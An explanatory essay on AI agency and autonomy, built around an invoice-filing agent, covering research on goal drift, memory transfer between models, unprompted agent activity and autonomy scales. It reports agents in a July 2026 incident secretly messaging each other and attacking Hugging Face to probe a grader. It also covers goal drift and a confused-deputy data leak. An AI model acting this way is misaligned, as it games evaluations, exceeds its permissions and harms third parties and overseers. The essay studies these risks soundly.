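s = (v_swap − v_own) / (v_source − v_own)

where v_own is how often the recipient does something with its own records, v_source is how often the source of the records does it, and v_swap is how often the recipient does it with the source's records. Suppose copy A compares 90% of invoices with their orders and copy B only 20%. If copy B does so for 62% after receiving copy A's notes, then s = (62 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 0.6, so copy B has moved 60% of the way towards copy A.

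*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to the first half of this test. The researchers placed 50 agents on three simulated social platforms. All the agents used the same model, but each had a fixed description of its character, called a persona, and a memory that it wrote itself. In a separate world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then made copies that combined one agent's persona with another's memory, and gave the copies personality tests.

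Across twenty pairs, ordinary agents with the authoritarian agent's memory moved about 60% of the way towards it on these tests. Agents with its persona and their own memory moved slightly less, also about 60%. The two effects add up to more than 100%, which makes sense if they overlap. The authoritarian persona had influenced what the agent wrote down, so the memory already contained some of the persona's character.

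Alisch and colleagues also swapped the records of two agents in a running world and restarted it. One was an ordinary agent, and the other was the authoritarian agent, which had gone silent by then. The ordinary agent took 49 actions in 24 hours with its own records and none with the authoritarian agent's. The swap had a weaker effect on the authoritarian agent, which took only four actions with the ordinary agent's records. The researchers moved the conversation history along with the memory, so either could have caused the change. All twenty pairs in the personality tests involved the same authoritarian agent and the same model.

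Memory isn't always necessary for a stable pattern. The researchers ran the original world ten times from the same starting point, without carrying memories from one run to the next. Pairs of agents that became regular correspondents in at least four runs were 1.9 times as common as expected by chance, after allowing for how sociable each agent was. The personas and the model seem to have given these agents lasting preferences about whom to talk to. The effect did not appear with a different model or with other sets of personas.

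Choi and colleagues ran the complementary test, keeping the records and changing the model. They used shopping, travel and web-search tasks from MemoryArena and replaced the model about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. The new model received the full record of its predecessor's reasoning and actions.

The new models often took on their predecessors' habits. When shopping with its own records, the larger of two Qwen models checked its work and mentioned the budget more often than the smaller one. After it inherited the smaller model's records, it did both about as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model improved when it inherited the larger one's records. In one case it copied the larger model's detailed search queries and bought the right product, after failing with short queries of its own. Performance still changed when the researchers compared only runs in which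 both models had got the same earlier tasks right and wrong, so the new model was getting more from the records than a list of correct purchases.

Summarising the records weakened this effect. The smaller Qwen model averaged 28.6 with the larger model's full records and 14.7 with summaries of them. When the larger model used the smaller model's records, summaries raised its score from 23.7 to 29.9, presumably because they left out some of the smaller model's bad habits.

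This matters for version C, whose notes are short summaries. After a change of model, version C may still have a note to check one firm's dates but check them differently, because the new model gets no example of how the old one did it. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) similarly holds that changing the model leaves most of an agent's stored content about itself in place but can alter how the agent uses it. Choi and colleagues put the records directly into the context, so their experiment doesn't show how habits pass through a memory that the harness has to search.

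Records, especially detailed ones, can carry much of the pattern of selection and interpretation from one model to another, and the model and the role description supply the rest. This fits the view that agency belongs to the whole configured system better than the view that it belongs to the model alone. It may also count against the idea that an agent's identity is internal to the model.

### Goal drift

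A detailed record can also preserve the wrong pattern. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. They had models run a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals.

The main drift score compares how a model invests under test conditions with how it invests when nothing interferes. If in the undisturbed run a model puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal, and in the test it puts in 60%, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measures drift through inaction, when a model fails to sell stocks that no longer suit its goal.

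In one test, four models received emails and news articles that pushed them towards a competing goal without ordering them to change. All four drifted from their assigned goal, though much less when their instructions firmly repeated it. In a harder test, the instructions told the models to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after long profit phases it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold.

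To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, which kept the original instructions just as far back in the context. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone didn't explain it. When they replaced the model's earlier responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such examples. This suggests that the models were partly copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

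Newer models resist this kind of pressure better, but they can pick up drift from another model's record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, since superseded. On their own, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash went on drifting. Some models that reasoned before answering could identify the right goal but struggled to act on it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. The effect depends heavily on the task, since almost all the models recovered in a second simulation, where they ranked patients in an emergency department.

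These experiments took place within one long context, without a separate store of notes, but they are relevant to version C because its notes also reach the model as context. They also show that steady behaviour doesn't by itself establish a steady goal. Arike and colleagues point out that a model under pressure can stay on course just by repeating its early responses. Repetition can be distinguished from pursuit of the goal only when the goal requires something new.

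Menon and colleagues tested this by having a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewriting its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The model kept its own record of the earlier rounds. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned first usually succeeded.

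The company could do the same with version C. Suppose it decides in February that queries about dates annoy its suppliers, and changes the standing instructions to file every invoice under its order date. Version C still has a year of notes about writing to suppliers. If version C stops sending queries but still looks up the packaging firm's orders, it is using what it learned to follow the new instructions. If it keeps writing to the firm, its notes have preserved a habit that no longer serves the company's goal.

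## Where the initiative comes from when a system acts unprompted

In the tests so far, the experimenter supplied an invoice or a prompt and watched what the system did with it. *Agency and Agents*, an essay by the management professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, is more concerned with how the work starts, and defines agency as "the initiative to act". Mollick observes that for most of the past few years, an AI waited in a chat window for a request. Even when it could do hours of work, a person generally had to decide what to give it. He thinks this is no longer always true.

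Version C wrote to the packaging firm without being asked, but that alone doesn't show that it has agency by this definition, because version A also files invoices each morning without being asked. Systems can act unprompted for several reasons, and only some of them leave the model anything to decide.

### Timers, events and decisions

Versions A and B open the inbox at 7 a.m., even on public holidays, because a programmer wrote that time into a schedule. The initiative came from the programmer, who made the decision once, in advance, and the script carries it out each time it runs.

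An outside event can also start a run. The packaging firm chose when to send the email that started version C on Monday, and the company had chosen to let incoming mail start the agent. This kind of trigger doesn't need a model. A programmer could connect version A to the mail server so that the same script ran whenever a message arrived.

Version C set the Thursday timer itself, in that the model's output determined whether there would be a timer, when it would go off and the wording of the reminder. However, the supplier's email had started the run in which Version C set the timer, and any run can be traced back to something outside the system. A clerk who reads that email and writes "chase packaging firm" in a diary is also responding to something external, but we would still say that the clerk took the initiative in chasing the reply.

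A programmer could also write a rule that sets a three-day timer after every query, and the database entry would look identical. To tell whether the timer came from a rule or from the model's own choice, the company could replay Monday's run with a line added to the invoice email saying the supplier's office is closed until Friday. A rule would still set the timer for Thursday, while a model choosing the day to suit its purpose should pick a later one.

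The last possibility is that the model decides, on waking, whether anything is worth doing. Suppose the company adds a heartbeat that wakes version C every hour. The heartbeat fixes when the model runs, but the model can look through the inbox and stop without doing anything. Version A also does nothing when the inbox is empty, but its rule leaves it no alternative. Version C might also notice that a supplier who invoices every month has sent nothing in November, and send a message asking whether an invoice has gone missing. No incoming message could have prompted this, because the problem is a missing message.

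A log of hourly activity wouldn't show whether version C was making such decisions, so relying on one is another way to mistake a schedule for a choice.

### What current products leave to the model

OpenAI's dots are a clear current example of software that looks for something to do. *Introducing dots* (OpenAI, September 29, 2026) describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". According to the *ChatGPT release notes* (OpenAI, 2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. The dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations.

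*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of "proactive research", which a dot does when its user isn't working with it. The dot reads the user's connected apps with read-only tools and "looks for ways to help in the background". One early tester's dot noticed that the tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved.

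Something in OpenAI's system has to start each round of this research, and the model then determines what is worth raising from what it reads. In the invoice case, the model found the problem and prepared a remedy on its own initiative, but the tester decided to send it. The standard for what is worth raising also comes partly from the user. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, says that a dot learns its user's preferences, way of thinking and expected quality of work.

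In December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. Its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gave more examples of help that comes before the user asks. In one, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. These examples advertise what dots can do, but don't show how often dots find something useful or interrupt for no good reason.

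Pulse was a forerunner of Dots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented it as a way for ChatGPT to start the conversation. Pulse researched topics without being asked and delivered updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps. Other features leave less for the model to decide. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* mentions a prompt telling the agent to watch for new account activity and refresh a website every morning at 8.

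| Feature | What the schedule, event or user fixes | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Morning refresh in ChatGPT Work | The time and the job | How to update the site |
| ChatGPT automation started by a connected app | The kind of change to follow and what to do about it | Which changes match, and how to carry out the response |
| Pulse | The sources and the user's stated interests | What to research and report |
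| Background research by a dot | The goal, the connected apps and the read-only limit | What to look into and what to raise with the user |
| OpenClaw agent with a heartbeat | The interval between wake-ups | Whether to do anything before going idle again |

A helpful reminder can look like initiative even when the system has decided little or nothing. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru who is building a kitchen assistant called Pantry Brain on OpenClaw. It scans groceries, tracks their expiry dates and reminds the consultant to use the food in time. A script with a list of dates could send the same reminders. A script that notices a forgotten invoice, a cheaper television and a clash in a volunteer rota would be much harder to write in advance.

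### Agents with no task

All these products serve aims that a user supplied. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) removed the task. In Szeider's agent loop, the model's last reply in each cycle became a private note that started the next cycle, so the agent continued without a timer or an outside event.

The agent could write, read, search and delete entries in a memory that persisted between cycles. It could also send messages to a human operator, who generally wrote only in reply. It had no other way to affect the outside world and could not run any code it wrote. Its instructions included the sentence, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

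Szeider tested six models, all since superseded: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran three times, for ten cycles each time, and Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

In seven runs, the agent chose its own project and worked through it. One o3 agent began by reviewing what it already knew about how ants find routes. By the third cycle or soon after, it had proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes. It then analysed the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, but it found four bugs by reasoning through the code.

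In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its notes about itself instead, recorded that the prediction had failed and designed a better test. In the remaining seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. One Opus agent started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

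The pattern depended heavily on the model. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects, and all the Opus runs produced philosophy. Only Grok showed all three patterns. If runs fell into the patterns at random in these proportions, a given model would have only about a 13% chance of showing the same pattern in all three of its runs. We would then expect this of fewer than one of the six models, but it happened with three.

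Szeider set the models to generate text with little randomness, which makes repeated runs of the same model more alike. Three matching runs are therefore weaker evidence of a stable tendency than they seem. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all six had the same instructions.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. The agents had almost no means of prolonging a session, so the lack of attempts shows little. They could have asked the operator for more tools at any time, so the lack of requests is a little more informative.

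### Posting times on Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, observers often cannot tell whether an agent acted unprompted. Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026, and soon became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and declared hostility to humanity. But people could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let anyone post under an agent's name.

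Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two using the times of posts. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, whose heartbeat woke them every four hours or more to browse the forum and decide whether to post or comment. Li reasoned that an agent following its heartbeat would post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompting it would break the rhythm. The measure was the coefficient of variation,

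CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average gap between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those gaps. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0. If its gaps are instead 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still four hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours and the score is 1.3.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days, and could score the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were unclear. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

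The method has trouble with agents that decide whether to post. Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wake-ups between posts then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores about 0.71, even though nobody prompted it. To score below 0.5, it must post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. A selective agent could easily score above 1 if interesting discussions come in bursts, while a simple script on a timer would score lowest. Li's "autonomous" group therefore favours agents that post almost every time they wake and so exercise the least discretion over whether to post.

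*Form Without Function* (2026) is also evidence against treating irregular timing as a sign of human prompting. It examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found irregular timing in 99. Their typical gaps were under four minutes, often under one, which the paper concluded was too fast for people and strongly indicated automation. It counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

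Li checked the classification against a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents had to log in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first. But Li also writes that heartbeat-driven agents came back before human operators did, citing a rise in the share of autonomous agents from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. These accounts conflict, so the shutdown gives the classification little support.

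The finding about viral themes is also weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. Since 15.3% of all scored agents counted as autonomous, four random agents would include no autonomous ones about half the time. The security flaw is still a good reason to doubt that the agents came up with the famous posts themselves, but the posting times add little evidence.

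### Goals of their own or habits from training

Even if an agent posted without any human prompting, its topic may have come from its set-up. *Autoreflection* describes a Moltbook agent called eudaemon_0 that was almost certainly automated, since nearly half its comments came less than five seconds after the previous one. It wrote mostly about how agents can trust one another, a topic close to its regular job of building a security tool for communication between agents. Moltbook's instruction file also suggested that agents share something they had helped "their human" with, and before the shutdown about 17% of posts used that kind of language.

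Szeider's instructions also pushed the agent to act. They described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that sat idle would have been disobeying them. But under the same instructions, o3 designed an algorithm and Opus wrote philosophy, so the models must have contributed something. Szeider thinks they were most likely reproducing patterns from their training.

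This doesn't settle whether the agents had goals, because training can produce goals as well as habits. On Butlin's account, for example, a system gets its goals by learning from rewards. It is more useful to look at what stayed the same when conditions changed. GPT-5 made something in each of its three runs, but what it made varied, and included a system for organising personal knowledge. That looks more like a habitual way of responding to an open-ended prompt than a lasting desire for any particular result.

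The case for a goal is stronger within a run. The o3 agent worked on its ant algorithm for most of its ten cycles, with each step preparing for the next, though nobody had assigned the project. Habit could have led the agent to the project, and the agent could still have pursued it as a goal, just as someone who always tidies up when bored may set out to finish the garage.

Researchers could test how persistent such a goal is by deleting the notes about ants halfway through and seeing whether the agent returns to the project. They could also tell the agent that it may stop at any time, or assign it a different task and see whether it uses any spare cycles to work on ants. An agent that kept returning to the project under these conditions would have something closer to a goal of its own than any of Szeider's runs showed.

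The agents' accounts of their motives are poor evidence of why they acted. The Gemini agent explained its failed prediction by saying it had felt "a strong internal pull" to consult its notes. In another part of the study, Szeider had all six models take over each of the 18 histories and rate how much conscious experience they had on a ten-point scale. The same history could receive anything from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it.

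These tendencies matter in practice even if they are only habits. Suppose version C runs when its inbox is empty, with standing instructions to "be useful". One model might start reorganising the invoice folders, while another might fill the memory store with reflections on its role. Switching models could therefore change what version C does unasked, even if the company kept the same instructions.

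### Asking, waiting and declining to act

Mollick's main example of initiative is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI that Fenoglio called unsupervised execution. People started the agents and gave them the goal of scoring well on a set of hacking problems, some of them impossible. The agents found a way to leave one another messages through a software download service. They shared discoveries and recruited others for risky experiments, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to learn about a grader they expected to inspect their methods, though only their answers were checked.

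Mollick points out that none of these agents was set up to ask a person for anything. Mollick thinks agents should take the initiative in asking people too, and proposes giving a group of agents a "facilitator" to work out when to involve them. It would involve people when an action needs approval, when a person knows more, when the work would benefit from ideas unlike the AI's own, or when a decision is interesting enough that a person would want to make it.

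On this view, an agent can show initiative by handing a decision back. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) extends the idea to waiting and doing nothing. Ferreira argues that most current agents can work out what to do once something triggers them, but are much less able to judge whether anything needs doing, and calls this the activation problem. To solve it, an agent must determine whether and when to respond, and whether to act, ask, monitor, defer or deliberately hold back.

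Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. It should raise the warning at once, wait for a pause to mention the health alert, and summarise the messages later. If the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they would come first. An assistant that interrupted the user for all three would fail despite noticing everything, because it would not have judged what mattered.

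Ferreira treats agency as a matter of degree. A system that acts only when told can still be an agent, but one that also judges whether, when and how to act has more agency. So holding back can show more agency than acting, if the agent holds back because of what it found and the action would have been automatic. When version C reads on Thursday that the packaging firm's office is closed, moves its timer to Friday and sends nothing, it shows more agency than a script that sends a reminder every three days. Ferreira's argument is theoretical and reports no experiments.

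Mollick defines agency as the initiative to act. By that definition, an agent that considers writing to a supplier and decides against it seems to show none. An employee who does excellent work but never starts anything unasked also lacks initiative, but still has agency. Initiative matters a great deal when people decide how to use these systems, but Mollick's definition is too narrow to cover everything that counts as acting towards a goal.

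Restraint leaves little to observe. Version C might send nothing on Thursday because it judged that a reminder would be pointless, because the harness failed to load the note about the query, or because the model ended the run. Ferreira wants agents to record why they held back, but a model's stated reason may not be what produced its behaviour. The company can learn more by replaying Thursday's run with the office open and the query still unanswered. If version C now sends a reminder, it probably waited because the office was closed. If it still sends nothing, its silence on Thursday was not evidence of judgement.

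## How agency differs from unrestricted autonomy

An AI system can choose its own steps within tight limits. Version C's model determines whether it sends the packaging firm a reminder on Thursday, but the company sets which addresses it can write to, how much it can spend and when it has to stop. Such limits are separate from agency, although people who hear that a system has agency may picture one without them. Even a system that chooses nothing can run with hardly any limits.

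### Choice and independence

Suppose one of version C's ten tools makes payments. If the company removes that tool, the number of possible sequences of five tool calls falls from 100,000 to 9⁵, or 59,049. The company could also limit each run to ten minutes and 50 cents of model calls, but the model would still have to work out whether to query an invoice, file it or pass it to a clerk.

Limits can even give version C more to decide. Foster distinguishes a resource limit, which stops a program once it has used too much, from a budget, which an agent can take into account as it works. If version C had only enough money left to check three of Monday's ten invoices properly, it could start with the largest or check all ten more quickly. Foster also recommends predicting an agent's spending and intervening early, because stopping the agent after it has spent the money doesn't get the money back.

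A script can have a lot of power without making any choices. Suppose the company gives version A a login to its bank account and a rule to pay all invoices from listed suppliers at 7 a.m. Nobody approves the payments, so a forged invoice that appeared to come from a listed supplier's address could cost the company a lot of money.

| | A person approves its actions | It runs unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
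| Little choice | Version A, with a clerk confirming each filing | A script that pays every invoice from a listed supplier |
| Much choice | Version C, with a clerk approving each email | Version C, writing to suppliers and setting its own timers overnight |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) draws a similar distinction. In its examples, an agent that can only use a calculator but does sums in the background all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Counting tools is a rough measure of agency, though. A bank login makes the payment script far more powerful, but nothing in the script selects what to do with it.

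### Capability and authority

Foster separates what an agent can do from what its principal has authorised it to do. An agent may be able to send emails, spend money and delete a database without having permission to do so for every goal. Ordinary access control doesn't capture this distinction well, because it checks whether a program's account may perform an operation. If it let version C email a supplier about a wrong date, it would also let version C offer that supplier a two-year contract.

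We can write K for the set of actions that version C can perform and P(g) for the set that the company has authorised for goal g. The difference,

K \ P(g)

contains everything that version C can do but may not do for that goal. The contract offer is in this set when the goal is to settle a query. Taking away the email tool would remove the offer from K, but it would remove the legitimate query too. A narrower tool, which sends only questions about open invoices, would fit the company's permission better.

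An agent can also misuse authority on someone else's behalf. Suppose the packaging firm asks version C to attach the company's last three orders "for comparison", and one of them is from a competitor. Version C can read that order but the firm has no right to see it, so if version C attaches it, the firm has in effect borrowed the company's access. Security researchers call this the confused-deputy problem, and Foster argues that it recurs whenever an agent acts on text from an untrusted source. Foster also recommends that an agent handing part of its work to another agent pass on only some of its permissions and budget, in a form it can withdraw.

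### Permissions that outlast a task

Zhu and Cai, in their September 2026 review, object to ranking systems on a single ladder of autonomy. They use three independent dimensions:

- Delegated authority is what the system may change and whose approval it needs. It ranges from making recommendations, through reversible actions that a person approves, to changing things directly.
- Temporal persistence is how long goals, memory, credentials and obligations last. It ranges from a single reply to duties that recur or carry over between episodes.
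- Environmental coupling is how directly actions affect the world. It ranges from a simulation that someone can reset to shared social and physical settings where effects are hard to reverse.

A chatbot that drafts a query for a clerk is low on all three dimensions. Version C is higher on all three because it sends the query itself, follows it up on Thursday and deals with real suppliers. The payment script is also high on all three, although it makes no choices. The dimensions therefore describe what people have delegated to a system, not whether it has agency.

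Persistence covers both memory and permissions, but Zhu and Cai argue that lasting permissions carry a different risk from lasting memory. Suppose that in November the company gives version C access to its bank account to trace one missing refund, and nobody removes the access. By March the company may have changed its rules on payments, but version C can still move money. Removing the access would prevent this even if version C still had a note explaining how to make a transfer, while deleting all its notes would not. The payment script also has lasting permissions, since its login works every morning even though it has no memory of earlier runs.

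A note about a permission does not grant that permission, either. If version C's memory contains "the clerk approved refunds", the clerk may have approved only one refund, or an attacker may have planted the note. Zhu and Cai therefore want permissions recorded in a form that software can enforce, not in natural language. Each permission should name the resource, the operations it allows, any limit on value, an expiry date, whether the agent can pass it on and when a person must approve its use. One such permission might allow version C to send up to 20 emails a day to registered suppliers about open invoices until 31 January.

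### Scales of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for controlling undersea machines remotely. In the familiar version, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) describes how Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A computer can then have a high level of autonomy for analysis and a low one for decisions.

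Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant who gives advice and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs consent. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. In their example of report writing, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

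Scales of AI autonomy use labels inconsistently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale that uses "consultant" for the AI at level 2 and reserves "agent" for a fully autonomous AI at level 5. It notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so they would not count as agents on that scale.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four dimensions of AI agents. Autonomy runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it needs no oversight. Efficacy, from E.0 to E.5, combines how much the system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity runs from GC.0, where the system has no goal, to GC.5, where it can generate its own goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks and settings the system can handle.

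To compare the scales, suppose the company tries two permission settings. Under "ask first", version C discusses its plans with a clerk and can't file, send or pay anything until the clerk agrees. Under "act and report", it files invoices, writes to suppliers and pays up to $500 per invoice without asking. It needs approval for larger payments, and the clerk gets a daily summary.

| Scale | Ask first | Act and report |
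|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5: acts if the clerk approves | Level 7 for routine work: acts, then informs the clerk |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 3: the clerk is a consultant | Level 4: the clerk is an approver |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.3: relies on the clerk for critical decisions | A.4: works alone in set circumstances |
| Efficacy | E.2: small effects, all through a person | About E.3: small but direct effects |
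| Goal complexity | GC.3: breaks its goal into subgoals | GC.3 |
| Generality | Narrow: one inbox | Narrow |

The efficacy ratings are approximate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated, physical and "mediated" (where the system affects the world only through people), and a bank transfer that version C makes by itself fits none of these well. It is rated in the table like a physical action.

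The same model runs under both settings, and the company has changed only what the model may do without asking. Feng and colleagues would therefore say that the developer has chosen a different level of autonomy for an equally capable agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of the properties that make up AI agency, so for them removing the approval step also gives version C more agency. Their approach is useful to regulators, who need to know what a system might do unchecked, but less useful for deciding whether version C chooses, because the model compares the dates and selects the query in the same way whether or not a clerk must approve the email.

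### Working unsupervised and governing oneself

All these scales measure operational autonomy, or working without a person's involvement. In philosophy, autonomy often means self-government, or deciding which aims and standards to live by. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a related view of agency, associated with Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor, that emphasises reflecting on one's own desires. While a dog may simply eat when it is hungry, a person can ask why they eat when stressed, decide that anxiety shouldn't control their eating and adopt a rule for dinner.

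A clerk whose manager approves every email has little operational autonomy, but can still conclude that the company treats its suppliers unfairly and resign over it. A payment script could run unsupervised for ten years without governing itself. AlphaZero, a program that Chai and Railton discuss, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its play improved as its developers removed human input. It no longer depended on human teaching, but its developers had still given it the goal of winning.

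Moving version C from "ask first" to "act and report" therefore brings it no closer to self-government. To govern itself, it would have to be able to assess the goal of filing invoices by its own standards, and that assessment would have to affect what it did. If it said once that it no longer endorsed the goal, that would be weak evidence of self-government. Self-government doesn't require freedom from limits, since people can accept a spending cap at work and still run their own lives.

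### How much independence people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured operational autonomy in Claude Code, its programming agent, by timing each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may also have been trusting the agent with more ambitious work.

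New users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for problems.

The same research covered nearly a million tool calls by agents that other developers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude also rated the calls for autonomy and risk on ten-point scales, and the two were evidently separate in practice too. Routine system checks on a heartbeat averaged 8.0 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

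An AI system can choose most of its methods while people keep most of the control over its goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions.

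Approval can become a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by August users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests turned off. Users reviewed plans more carefully, rejecting 39% of them. In an experiment, researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

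An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for most users. With the checker on, Claude Code has more operational autonomy, because a person approves fewer of its actions. It may also be under tighter control, because the checker stops dangerous commands that people would have let through.

A person can also make the final decision without having much influence on it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. 86% of the time, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. If version C recommended an action under "ask first", the clerk's approval might likewise have little influence on the decision.

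People also have limited time to check agents' work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for people accounts for 80% of delays in Claude sessions. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to drop approval steps, even if agents have not become more reliable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how well people can oversee agents and intervene in their work, which would reveal more about control than running times do.

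### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people give up to an AI agent, the more risk they face. A language model's mistake may lead an agent to pick the wrong tool. Later steps then build on the mistake, and if the agent is fully autonomous, nothing limits the consequences. An attacker who hijacks an agent can steal private information and use it to find more victims, and people who trust the agent too much may not notice.

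"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Such a system could override human control, so the paper recommends semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. It also questions whether AI agents have the mental states that philosophers usually require for agency, and so does not count agency as a benefit that could offset the risks.

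Their scale ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. Version B is a "router", near the bottom. Version C is a "multi-step agent", one level below the top, because people decide which functions exist and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the top level, the model creates and runs new code. The ranking mostly reflects how much choice the model has. The payment script would rank at or below the bottom because no model directs it, but it could do more damage than version C. If version C wrote a short program to compare dates inside a sealed folder, it would reach the top level without exceeding any constraint. The argument works best against systems that can get past their limits, whether or not they write code. Zhu and Cai note that agents under test acted outside their intended environments in 2026.

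Zhu and Cai's alternative is "justified delegation", which means giving a system more authority only when evidence shows that it is competent at the task, stays within its permissions, reveals what it has changed and can return to a safe state when something goes wrong. A narrow agent with a good record might then warrant more authority than a more capable one whose work is hard to check.

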